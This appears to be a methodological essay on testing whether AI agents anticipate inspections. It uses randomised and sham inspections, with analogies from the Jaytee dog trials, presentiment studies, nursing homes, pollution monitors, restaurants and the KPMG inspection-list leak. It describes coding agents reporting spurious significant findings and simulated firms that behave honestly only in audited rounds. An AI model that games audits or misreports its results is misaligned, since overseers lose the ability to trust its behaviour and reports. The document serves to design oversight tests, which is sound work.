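It is easy to underestimate how much freedom an analyst has. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 reasonable versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, language models seemed to show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. An extra version takes seconds to run and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many without disclosing this in the published paper.

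Vaccaro proposes that researchers publicly commit to their plans before collecting data. Her template covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, the criteria for excluding data, and how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. For inspections, the plan should state the behaviour, the window, the hazard, the treatment of crashed runs, and either the number of inspections or the size of the bet. An evaluator who publishes the hash of a secret key before the first run could publish the analysis program at the same time.

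This matters more if an AI agent does the analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test at the usual threshold. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they counted. An evaluator can still give the logs to a coding agent if the instructions specify the calculation completely and do not ask the agent to look for something interesting.

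### Several measures at once

An agent that foresees an inspection might recheck its ledger, correct old entries, delete temporary files or write longer explanations. Measuring several of these is reasonable, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 measures then has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the required z from 1.645 to about 2.8. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the measures are related, as rechecking and correcting entries surely are. To detect the same leak as reliably as before, the evaluator needs about 400 inspections instead of 200. It may be better to name one main measure in the plan and treat the others as leads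 to follow up with new runs. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025), which proposes a similar check on characteristics recorded before a random treatment, also calls for a correction when several characteristics are tested.

Betting tests make this easier because the evaluator can average the stakes. *E-values* (2019) shows that the average of several stakes obeys the same limit on false alarms as a single stake. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, covers the general case in which the measures depend on each other in unknown ways. If one of 20 measures ends at 680 and the other 19 end at zero, the average is 34, still above the threshold of 20. This average shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the measure responsible. To single out a measure, the evaluator can require its own stake to reach 400, 20 times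 the usual threshold.

### Repeated inspections in one run

If inspections don't end the run, S continues over all later at-risk steps. Rechecks that follow up on an earlier inspection come mostly at steps with no second inspection due, so they cancel out on average. They still add noise unless the evaluator leaves out the first few steps after each inspection.

The false alarm rate needs no correction when inspections share a run, because each inspection depends on its own draw. Sharing a run can, however, reduce the test's power. Suppose the agent finds the file with the inspection times in one run out of twenty. If the evaluator collects 200 inspections from 10 long runs, there is a 60% chance that the agent never finds the file, which leaves no leak to detect. If the 200 inspections come from separate runs, the agent would find the file in about ten of them. The earlier power figures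 assume that leaks affect inspections independently, which isn't true of this kind of leak, so the evaluator should increase the number of runs.

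## Tests on animals and people with randomly timed or chosen events

In the 1990s, two research teams used randomly timed events to test whether a dog knew when his owner was coming home. They filmed the same dog and saw much the same pattern, but came to opposite conclusions. Much of the dispute is about how the dog's behaviour drifted over a session, a problem that also complicates tests of AI agents.

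### Jaytee and his owner's return

Jaytee was a terrier who belonged to Pam Smart, a secretary in Ramsbottom, near Manchester, who left him with her parents while she worked. According to the biologist Rupert Sheldrake, her parents noticed that on most weekdays Jaytee went to a window at about 4.30 p.m., roughly when Smart left work, and waited until she arrived. Jaytee could have learned her working hours, but he still seemed to anticipate her return after she lost her job in 1993, even though her parents usually didn't know when to expect her.

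An Austrian television company ran the first formal test in 1994. One crew followed Smart around a town centre while another filmed the dog. When the first crew decided to head back, Jaytee went to the porch and stayed there. *Can Animals Detect When Their Owners Are Returning Home?* (Wiseman, Smith and Milton, 1998) points out that this result is hard to evaluate without the film of the preceding hours, because Jaytee often went to the porch. Sheldrake tried to get that film but learned it was lost.

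Sheldrake and Smart then filmed more than a hundred of her absences themselves. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Jaytee (pet telepathy)*, an account sympathetic to Sheldrake, a camera on a tripod pointed at the window for up to four hours, and a judge who did not know the details of the trial scored the tapes. In some trials, Smart set off for home when she was paged at a randomly chosen time. Sheldrake and Smart (2000), in *A Dog That Seems to Know When His Owner Is Coming Home*, report that in these trials Jaytee was at the window for about 4% of the main part of Smart's absence and 55% of the time she was returning. Sheldrake puts the odds against chance at more than 100,000 to one and sees telepathy as the only explanation.

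Random paging prevents the dog from relying on routine, and Smart's parents couldn't tip him off because they didn't know the time either. The weak point is the comparison. Blackmore (1999) explains in *If the truth is out there, we've not found it yet* that Jaytee settled down when Smart left and went to look more often the longer she was away. She was away for at least an hour in all twelve random-return trials, so the comparison set her journey home against a period that included at least some time when the dog rarely got up. The long odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out the dog's growing restlessness.

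Suppose a dog ignores the window for the first 65 minutes of his owner's absence and then spends half his time there. If she sets off for home after 70 minutes, he will spend less than 4% of the time before she leaves at the window, and half of the time during her journey. If she sets off after two hours, he will spend 23% of the time before she leaves there. Restlessness that depends only on elapsed time can therefore produce a gap as wide as Sheldrake's, but it can't easily do so when absences vary a lot in length.

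### Waiting for a clear signal

Wiseman and colleagues ran four experiments with the dog Jaytee in 1995. Smith drove Smart to a place 5 to 11 miles away. The team divided each session into blocks, usually 18 of ten minutes each, and used a random number to pick the block in which the two would start back. Smart learned the time only seconds before leaving. Wiseman stayed behind to film Jaytee, and neither he nor the people in the house knew the time.

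A judge who didn't know it either then watched the film and noted when Jaytee first went to the porch for no obvious reason. The session was a success only if that visit fell in the chosen block. After the first experiment, Smart remarked that a longer visit might be a better sign, so later visits had to last more than two minutes to count.

| Experiment | Smart set off | Jaytee's signal | Visits to the porch or window |
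| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.00 | 19.57 | 13 |
| 2 | 14.18 | 13.59 | 12 |
| 3 | 21.39 | 21.31 | 4 |
| 4 | 10.45 | None | 8 |

Jaytee failed the test in all four sessions. In the fourth, he did go to the window at 10.44, but he left after ten seconds and was sick in the garden.

An advantage of this criterion is that a dog that knows nothing has at most a 1 in 18 chance of signalling in the right block (1 in 20 in the third experiment, which had 20 blocks), however restless he becomes, because every block is equally likely to be drawn. Over four sessions, luck would produce at least one success about 20% of the time and two or more about 1.6% of the time.

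The drawback is that a single early visit makes the dog fail the whole session. Suppose a dog responds every time his owner sets off, but also makes a long, unexplained visit in one in ten of the earlier blocks, slightly more often than Jaytee did. He would pass only 47% of sessions and fail four in a row about 8% of the time. The four failures are therefore fairly strong evidence against a dependable signal, but weak evidence against a tendency to wait at the window more while Smart was travelling. The experimenters could have measured this weakness with a positive control, a condition in which the effect should occur. For example, in a few sessions someone in the house could have told the dog, in words he knew, that Smart was on her way.

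The team's record of visits contains the weaker pattern. In the first experiment, Jaytee spent about 8% of the time at the porch before Smart set off and 50% during her journey. In the second, the figures were about 11% and 49%. Most of the later visits had visible causes, such as cars pulling up or a woman walking past, but Sheldrake plotted the data and counted them as a replication of his own results. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, Wiseman agreed in a 2009 interview that the two sets of studies had the same patterns and said the disagreement was about how to interpret them.

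### The comparison that would settle it

In *The 'Psychic Pet' Phenomenon*, Wiseman, Smith and Milton defend their criterion as a test of the only claim made at the time, that Jaytee clearly signalled when Smart started for home. They also argue that the pattern Sheldrake found could arise if Jaytee did little for a while after Smart left and then visited the porch more often and for longer. Her journey home always came last, so it would coincide with his most restless period.

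Sheldrake's best answer is a set of ten control sessions in which Smart stayed away overnight or came back at least an hour after filming ended. Jaytee still visited the window, but his visits did not increase as the evening went on. Sheldrake and Smart also found that the visits came earliest in short absences and latest in long ones, which would not happen if the dog were responding only to elapsed time.

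This evidence counts against simple restlessness. But control sessions are fully convincing only if a random draw picks them after the owner has left. Otherwise the days may differ in other ways. For instance, an owner who is going away for the night may pack a bag, and her family may not listen for her car. The pattern across short and long absences has a similar weakness, because Smart chose many of the return times herself and may have had habits that the dog could learn.

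Heap (2006), in *The Need to Tell a Good Story*, notes that Sheldrake also found Jaytee spending more time at the window in the ten minutes before Smart set off. This is awkward for Sheldrake's explanation, because a dog that senses his owner's decision should not react before she makes it. Sheldrake suggested that Smart was expecting the signal to return and that the dog picked up her expectation. He argued that in Wiseman's experiments, Smith could have tensed up as the time approached, and Smart could have noticed.

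The way the departure time was drawn left room for this reply. Smith knew the time before the session began, so he had a long time in which he could give something away. The blocks were also equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of a signal in the next block rose with each block that passed without one, and Smart had good reason to expect it more and more. A fresh draw in each block, with the same chance of a signal each time, would have avoided both problems.

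Heap proposes a simpler experiment, which involves filming the dog at a fixed time of day, say from 14.00 to 14.15, on some days when the owner is on her way home and on others when she isn't. Everything else should stay the same, especially the time she left the house. She has then been away equally long on both kinds of day, so restlessness affects them alike.

A test would need few sessions if the effect were as large as Sheldrake reports. Suppose that each day, after the owner has gone out, a coin toss decides whether she sets off for home before 14.00 or stays out until the evening, and that ten days split evenly. If the dog waits longer on all five early-return days than on any of the others, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. The twelve trials with random return times could also provide a partial answer. For each time Smart set off for home, an analyst could compare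 the dog's behaviour with its behaviour after the same length of absence in trials where she was still out.

### Bodily reactions before random pictures

*Investigating expectation effects using multiple physiological measures* (Siller, Ambach and Vaitl, 2015) describes a similar test on people that A. J. Good proposed in 1946. A person would sit in a dark room where a light flashed at random intervals, and the experimenter would check whether the person's brain waves tended to predict the flashes.

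Most later experiments have instead randomised which stimulus comes, but often not when it comes. In a typical one, a participant looks at a series of calm and violent pictures, each picked at random by a computer, while electrodes measure skin conductance, which increases with arousal. The researchers compare skin conductance in the few seconds before violent pictures with that before calm ones. If it differs, they call the effect presentiment. Because the participant may know exactly when the next picture will appear, these experiments don't test whether people can foresee the time of an event.

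They are closer to a test with sham events, and a difference beforehand again points to a leak or a fault.

*Predictive Physiological Anticipation Preceding Seemingly Unpredictable Stimuli* (Mossbridge, Tressoldi and Utts, 2012) combined 26 reports from seven laboratories and found such a difference. The average effect size was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.27), so the average difference was about a fifth as large as its typical variation between participants. Chance alone would produce such a result far less than once in a billion times. Studies rated higher in the paper's quality scoring had slightly larger effects.

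Duggan and Tressoldi (2018), in *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*, updated the 2012 analysis with 27 newer experiments and found an effect size of 0.28. They present this as confirmation, but they also included studies that had not measured the reaction after the stimulus, whereas the 2012 analysis required the differences before and after the stimulus to go in the same direction. Results varied much more between the newer experiments, and leaving out the new studies by Mossbridge and Tressoldi lowered the estimate to 0.22, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.39.

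Critics suspect that researchers tried several analyses or left failures unpublished. Mossbridge and colleagues estimated that four studies with negative effects were missing, and that including them would lower the average effect only to 0.18. They also repeated the analysis with skin measurements alone, which give researchers fewer choices than brain scans do, and found an effect of 0.17. In the update, the average effect was 0.31 in preregistered studies, where researchers had committed to an analysis in advance, and 0.24 in the rest. That is a fair reply to the critics, although only four studies were preregistered.

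### How expectation can imitate foresight

*Predicting the unpredictable* (Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2014) discusses a subtler explanation called expectation bias. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy will think, after several calm pictures, that a violent one is due, and will become more aroused with each calm picture. This can distort the results when each person's data are averaged separately, even though the computer's next choice does not depend on the participant's arousal.

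Suppose each participant sees only three pictures, and a fair coin decides whether each one is calm (C) or violent (V). Arousal before a picture equals the number of calm pictures in a row just before it. The eight possible orders are equally likely:

| Order | Arousal before each picture | Average before violent pictures | Average before calm pictures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
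| CCC | 0, 1, 2 | – | 1 | – |
| CCV | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| CVC | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| CVV | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| VCC | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| VCV | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| VVC | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VVV | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – | – |

Six of the orders contain both kinds of picture, and their average difference is +0.5. The participants seem more aroused before violent pictures, although none of them can foresee anything.

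For example, arousal reaches 2 before the last picture in both the CCV and CCC orders. In CCV, that 2 is the only reading before a violent picture, so it is the entire violent-picture average. In CCC, it is one of three readings before calm pictures, and the researchers have to drop that participant because there is no violent picture to compare with.

The difference disappears if the researchers pool the pictures from all eight orders, because the total arousal is 5 before the 12 violent pictures and 5 before the 12 calm ones. The test statistic S for inspections also avoids the error because it adds up every step without first averaging each run. Here S would be 5 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.

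The false difference shrinks towards zero as each person sees more pictures, so Mossbridge and colleagues checked whether studies with more trials per person had smaller effects. They found no significant relationship, but this is only weak reassurance. Their estimate of the correlation was −0.19, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.17, which is consistent with a substantial decline in effect size.

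They also point out that 19 of the 26 studies checked whether arousal rose with the number of calm pictures, or made a similar check, and none found that expectation could explain its result. But a small study can easily miss such a rise. They concede that studies with larger effects tend to report more of these checks, so a comparison between studies with and without them may be skewed.

A cleaner remedy is to analyse only the first picture each person sees, because no earlier pictures can have created an expectation. Several experiments in the 2018 update did this, so expectation bias cannot explain the whole literature, although it could have inflated many of the older results.

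Siller and colleagues tried to separate expectation from presentiment directly. They had 154 people steal ten objects from an office in a staged crime, then showed them pictures of stolen and other objects while recording skin conductance, heart rate and breathing. Each object appeared exactly five seconds after the participant pressed a key. The bodily measures showed signs of expectation but no evidence of presentiment. Siller and colleagues caution that their study differed too much from earlier designs to show whether expectation had caused the earlier results.

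### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The Transparent Psi Project repeated an experiment that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. People guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer picked the position only after the guess. Bem reported that they found erotic pictures 53.07% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science by increasing the credibility of research reports* (Kekecs and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of 49.89% in the repeated experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants across several laboratories.

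A panel that included both supporters and opponents of Bem's claim agreed on the experiment's design. The software sent data straight to a public archive as they came in, so no laboratory could secretly drop a day of unfavorable data. The experimenters filmed practice sessions to show that they followed the procedure, and outside auditors monitored the project. The experiment measured guesses rather than bodily reactions, so it does not refute the presentiment studies, but it shows that a reported effect can disappear under close supervision.

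A joint panel might also have spared the two Jaytee teams years of argument, since each judged the films by a measure the other rejected. An evaluator testing a company's AI agent could ask the company to agree to the analysis plan before the first run, so that the company can't easily dispute the measure afterwards.

### The same errors with sham inspections

A test with sham inspections can have both the problem in the Jaytee trials and the one in the picture experiments. Suppose a bookkeeping agent sees an inspector log in several times during a run, and each login has a 20% chance of leading to an inspection, which ends the run. The agent treats each false alarm as a sign that an inspection is due, so it rechecks one entry after the first login, two after the second and three after the third.

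In a run where the third login leads to an inspection, the agent rechecks three entries before the inspection and an average of 1.5 before the shams. Because the inspection always comes last, as Smart's return did, every run with at least one sham will show more rechecking before the inspection than before the shams. An evaluator who averaged these differences would wrongly report a leak.

The evaluator can avoid this by comparing third logins only with other third logins. About a fifth of them lead to inspections, but the agent rechecks three entries whether or not an inspection follows.

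## What the inspection of firms and institutions shows

A firm has more to gain from foreseeing an inspection than a dog has from foreseeing his owner's return, because the firm may avoid a fine or a bad report. Regulators seldom draw inspection dates at random, so their records don't offer as clean a test as the bookkeeping agent would. They still show what firms do when they have a rough idea of when inspectors are due, or when they have a published calendar, an hour's notice or a stolen list of targets.

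### Nursing homes between inspections

In the United States, state agencies must inspect each nursing home without notice at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team of inspectors stays for about five days and lists every violation, or "deficiency", it finds. The findings are public and can lead to fines or the loss of government contracts.

Nursing homes can predict roughly when inspections will come. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. If the chance of an inspection were the same every week and the average gap were still about 53 weeks, only about 16% would. The actual hazard (the chance of an inspection this week, given that none has come since the last one) stays low for about 35 weeks and then climbs steeply.

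To see whether homes responded, Gandhi and colleagues built an index of effort from payroll records of staffing and two measures of care, the shares of patients free from physical restraints and from antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might still return to check that the home had corrected its deficiencies. It was low and flat in the middle of the cycle, then rose with the hazard. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. Survival rates predicted from patients' health before admission barely changed over the cycle, so sicker patients don't seem to explain the lower survival in the middle. Effort also rose faster in states with shorter inspection cycles, as expected if homes respond to the hazard.

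A home can behave this way knowing only the current date and the date of its last inspection, so the rise in effort is not evidence of a leak.

Firms in other industries could do the same. Gandhi and colleagues plot the hazard for nine kinds of American inspection, including those of mines, public housing, drug manufacturers and New York restaurants. For all nine, the time since the last inspection helps predict the next one. The monthly hazard reaches tens of per cent for nursing homes but only about 2% for makers of food and cosmetics.

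These curves pool many firms, which can distort their shape. Suppose half of all firms face a 10% chance of inspection every month and the other half face 2%. The pooled hazard starts at 6% and falls to about 4% after a year. It falls because inspectors reach most of the high-risk firms first, even though no single firm's hazard has changed. Pooling of this kind can only make a hazard seem to fall, so it cannot explain the rise for nursing homes.

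### Looking for tip-offs

Some homes might also have known the exact date. A patient advocacy group has reported anecdotes of homes bringing in staff and supplies before inspections. Gandhi and colleagues looked in two ways for evidence that homes knew the date.

The first test was whether homes had more deficiencies when inspections came earlier than expected. A home that knew its inspection date could prepare equally well for an early or late inspection, but one that guessed the date from the time since its last inspection would be less ready for an early one. Among inspections 45 to 65 weeks after the previous one, each week earlier was associated with 0.011 more deficiencies (standard error 0.004), after adjusting for the home, the state and year, and the calendar week. Homes also had more deficiencies when the gap between inspections was shorter than their previous gap.

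Both results suggest that early inspections surprised the homes, but the effect is small. An inspection ten weeks earlier would find about 0.11 more deficiencies, compared with an average of 5.5. The results could also arise because state agencies have some discretion over scheduling. If they visit a home early because they have heard of trouble there, they will find more deficiencies whether or not the home expected the visit. Choosing inspection dates at random would rule out this explanation.

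The other check followed staffing day by day, from three weeks before each inspection to three weeks after. Gandhi and colleagues got the start dates of inspections from 2017 to 2019 through a Freedom of Information Act request. Staffing did not rise before the inspectors arrived, but it jumped when they did and stayed high for about four days.

Gandhi and colleagues needed the request because the public data give the dates on which inspections ended. Suppose inspectors arrive at a home on Monday and leave on Friday, and the home brings in extra staff from Monday to Thursday. If an analyst dates the inspection to Friday, the extra staffing appears to come one to four days before it, as if the home had been tipped off. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the public dates, they got this false early spike. Late logging can create the same false sign of a tip-off in a test of an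 AI agent.

The jump during inspections shows that homes can change their staffing within a day of learning that inspectors have come. This makes the lack of an earlier rise more informative, but the jump is not a full positive control. Gandhi and colleagues think that homes call in extra staff to help the inspectors, which a home with a tip-off would have no reason to do early. It might instead tidy its records or clean the kitchen, which payroll data would not show. Tip-offs to a few homes could also disappear in an average over thousands. The evidence therefore suggests that homes anticipate when an inspection is likely, and there is no sign that they know the date, but it can't exclude an occasional warning.

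Staffing stays fairly high until the last follow-up visit and then drops at once. This suggests that homes adjust quickly to how likely they think an inspection is.

### What unpredictable timing might gain

Gandhi and colleagues found that effort rises with the weekly risk of inspection, but the first few percentage points of risk add more effort than the next few. Spreading the risk evenly should therefore produce more effort from the same number of inspections.

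For example, suppose a home adds 5 hours of staffing in a week when the chance of inspection is 2%, and 10 hours when it is 10%. If the chance is 10% in one week out of five and zero in the others, the home adds an average of 2 hours a week. If it is 2% every week, the home adds 5 hours a week, although inspections are equally frequent under both schedules.

To estimate this gain, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which homes weigh effort against the benefit of doing well if inspectors come. They simulated three kinds of inspection timing at the present frequency. In the model, the regulator's information about the homes' quality ranges from 0% (none) to 100% (exact knowledge).

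| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed interval of 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |

A constant hazard would save 92 more lives a year than the present pattern. This 10% gain is about what the regulator would get from 10% more inspections. The regulator would have 2.7% less information, but that figure understates the loss because the model assumes the regulator already knows the permanent part of each home's quality, which accounts for almost 47 of the 56.3 points. Only the remaining 9.6 points depend on recent inspections, and a constant hazard loses 1.5 of them, or about a sixth.

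All these figures come from a model, and no home in the data faced a constant hazard. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, 88 to 96 lives, covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that homes behave differently than the model assumes. The estimate has changed since an earlier version of the paper (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025), in which the gain was 12.2% and the loss of information was 2.6%.

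The legal limit of 15 months between inspections is another obstacle. With a constant hazard and the present average gap, about 29% of gaps would exceed 65 weeks, or roughly 15 months. States could force an inspection at the limit, but homes would then see it coming.

### A published calendar

Many American monitors of particle pollution (fine dust and soot) have sampled the air only every sixth day to save money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posted the sampling dates online for the year ahead, so nearby polluters could find out exactly when the air would be sampled.

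Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was about level across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when monitoring took place.

Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar. The study found no such gap around monitors that sampled every day, or around monitors of toxic air pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. The most convincing comparison uses 490 closures of sites that sampled every six days. The EPA's calendar continued after each closure, so Zou could still compare the days that would have been monitored with the rest. The gap was about 2.1% while the sites operated, and it disappeared after they closed.

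The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it. Counties that break the limit face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal money for roads, so local governments have a motive to respond. They can do so by issuing public warnings on days with bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that such warnings were 10% more likely to start on monitored days. This difference amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied, so the warnings probably explain only part of the gap.

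The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 2014 to 2020 and found that pollution near monitors that sampled every third day was about 9% higher when they were off. The results for monitors that sampled every sixth day were inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, had found a clear gap for six-day monitors and a gap of less than 0.3% for three-day monitors.

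The difference in years may explain some of this, and so may the difference in measurements. The Inspector General's pollution estimates came from a model that combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors. A monitor provides no readings on days when it is off, so the estimates might differ between monitored and unmonitored days even if the air quality was the same. Zou's satellite measure does not have this problem. A test of an AI agent likewise needs a measure of behaviour that works the same way whether or not an inspection is coming.

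The Inspector General also found about 4% more pollution on unscheduled days when daily monitors were off. The Inspector General raised the possibility that state and local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air, but found no evidence of malice at any particular site. If they do, expected pollution determines when monitoring happens, so higher pollution on days without monitoring does not show that polluters knew in advance when monitors would be off.

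The Inspector General recommended that the EPA restrict access to the calendar, and the EPA agreed. This may help less than expected because the dates still follow a regular cycle, so anyone who learns one sampling date can work out the others by counting every third or sixth day.

### An hour's notice

Restaurants can learn about an inspection from their neighbours. In Las Vegas, a health inspector often visits several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall, so all except the first have some time to find out. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants that were sometimes inspected first and sometimes later. The later inspections began an average of 84 minutes after the inspector reached the building.

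Inspectors gave a restaurant 21% more demerits (penalty points) when they inspected it first than when they inspected it later. They also cited it for 31% more critical violations, which are directly related to food poisoning.

Makofske then separated violations that staff can correct quickly from those they cannot. Inspectors found 26% more procedural violations, such as failures to wash hands, in the restaurants they inspected first, but only 5% more violations involving problems such as plumbing, refrigeration or pests, a difference close to zero. This second group works as a negative control because staff cannot replace a refrigerator or get rid of an infestation in 84 minutes. If inspectors were stricter at the start of a visit, they should have found more of both kinds of violation in the first restaurants.

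Tired inspectors might still overlook unwashed hands more easily than broken plumbing. To test this, Makofske kept only the later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, and the difference in demerits hardly changed. Inspectors might also start with the restaurants they expect to be worst, but the result held when Makofske adjusted for each restaurant's previous score. Inspectors could still have some other reason for the order of their visits, which randomizing the order would rule out.

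Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, had earlier found smaller differences in Los Angeles. Food businesses had 7.75% more violations, and 16% more of the most serious kind, on days when theirs was the only inspection in the building than on days with several. The Los Angeles records gave the date of each inspection but not the time, so the study counted even the first business inspected on a day with several inspections as forewarned. With two inspections a day, half of the businesses counted as forewarned would have had no warning, which would halve the measured difference.

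An inspector's arrival warns a restaurant in the same way that a visible login warns the bookkeeping agent. The Las Vegas results suggest that such a warning can change behaviour considerably.

### A stolen list of inspections

KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained its regulator's actual choices of which audits to inspect. The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects some of the audits that accounting firms carry out for public companies, and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before.

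*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes a leak of inspection plans. In 2015, KPMG hired a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting its audits. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, along with the criteria for choosing them. KPMG had already locked the workpapers (the records of its auditors' work) for all but two of those audits, and it seems to have changed none of them. But senior staff told him to explain to some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, which could help them prepare for the inspectors' questions.

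In 2016, senior staff obtained the new list and ran a programme to review and revise workpapers for audits KPMG had already signed off. The firm's inspection results improved substantially. In 2017, they obtained the list again, but colleagues discovered this and reported it to the firm's leaders before anyone could change the relevant workpapers.

The list leaked in all three years, but KPMG revised workpapers because of it only in 2016. A test that looked for revised workpapers would have missed the other two leaks, one of which came too late for revisions. The inspection results would not have revealed the scheme either, because a higher score could also mean that KPMG's audits had improved.

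In April 2015, KPMG had also hired an outside consultant to forecast which audits the PCAOB would inspect the following year. Such a forecast can work without secret information because the PCAOB typically selects audits by analysis and not purely by chance. KPMG staff then gave the consultant the confidential criteria. These would help predict which audits were more likely to be inspected, as the time since the last visit does for a nursing home, whereas the list showed which audits the PCAOB had actually picked.

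Choosing audits by analysis also makes a leak harder to prove, because a firm's staff may reopen the workpapers of risky audits more often even if nobody has seen the list. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing some audits at random. Suppose it secretly picks 50 of a firm's audits by lot, and the firm ordinarily reopens the workpapers of 2% of its audits. Without a leak, about one of the 50 should have reopened workpapers by the time the regulator announces its choice. The probability of finding ten or more by chance is less than one in a million.

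### When random timing helps an inspector

Inspectors usually choose between random and fixed dates for other reasons. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), by the economists Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, models a firm that wants a reputation for quality and a regulator that pays for each inspection. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort, the best policy is random inspections with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. If it mainly wants information about the firm's quality, periodic reviews on fixed dates are better.

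Fixed inspection dates keep information more current because they avoid long gaps. If inspections come exactly every 50 weeks, the latest result is 25 weeks old on average. If there is instead a 1-in-50 chance of an inspection each week, regardless of when the last one was, the latest result is about 50 weeks old on average, because any given week is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

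This matters most when quality changes at an intermediate pace. In the nursing-home model, half of any temporary change in a home's quality wears off in about 13 weeks. A 25-week-old result is therefore already a poor guide to the changing part of quality, so the regulator loses fairly little if the result is 50 weeks old instead. If quality changed over several years, the extra 25 weeks would also matter little, because even the older result would still be a good guide.

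Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023), show that the best timing also depends on what the worker's effort achieves. In their model, a worker runs a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the employer fires the worker if an inspection reveals shirking. Random inspections are best when effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones when it mainly brings breakthroughs sooner.

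Whether random or fixed inspection dates work better depends on how long a neglected project lasts. If neglect causes breakdowns, a shirker's project may collapse before a distant inspection, so the inspection deters little. Random timing works better here because there is always some chance of an inspection soon. If neglect only delays a breakthrough, a later fixed date works better. The shirker's project will probably still be running then, while a hard worker may have finished, which saves the employer the cost of inspecting. Nursing care and bookkeeping seem closer to the breakdown case, since careful work in both mostly prevents harm.

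Random timing can also fail if people ignore small risks. Suppose the nursing home in the staffing example ignores any weekly risk below 5%. A steady 2% risk would then lead to no extra staffing, while a 10% risk in one week out of five would still lead to an average of 2 extra hours a week.

These arguments concern how to motivate people or learn about their work, not how to detect a leak. To deter carelessness, an inspector needs firms to know that inspections happen and to fear the consequences, but a test for leaks can work even if the agent faces no penalty for bad work. Fixed dates may suit a regulator who wants information, but they don't work for detecting leaks, because an agent that knows the schedule can anticipate an audit without a leaked cue.

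A regulator can pursue both aims by publishing the inspection rate and keeping the dates secret, but the deterrent benefit then depends on that secrecy. If every nursing home learned its randomly drawn date well in advance, the number of lives saved would probably be closer to the model's figure for fixed dates.

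## What has been observed in AI agents

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that runs this test on agents built on language models, though they have studied several parts of it separately. The closest match to the whole test is a simulation of firms and an auditor that used no language models.

### When a firm knows the schedule

Burnat and Davidson simulated an auditor that checks 4 of 12 rounds, picked at random. They scripted one firm that knows which rounds were picked, reports honestly in those, and exaggerates by 5 percentage points in the rest. They then kept the draw secret and replaced this firm with two simple substitutes. One exaggerates in every round, and the other guesses which rounds will be audited and is honest only in those.

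| Firm | Average exaggeration in audited rounds | Simulations in which the auditor caught it | Average rounds before detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the audited rounds | 0 points | 0 of 30 | – |
| Exaggerates in every round | 5.0 points | 30 of 30 | 1.3 |
| Guesses the audited rounds | 3.6 points | 30 of 30 | 2.1 |

The informed firm might as well have faced no audits. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposed design for long-lived personal agents, argues that this is true of predictable audits in general, so its scheduler randomises which of an agent's claims the auditor checks.

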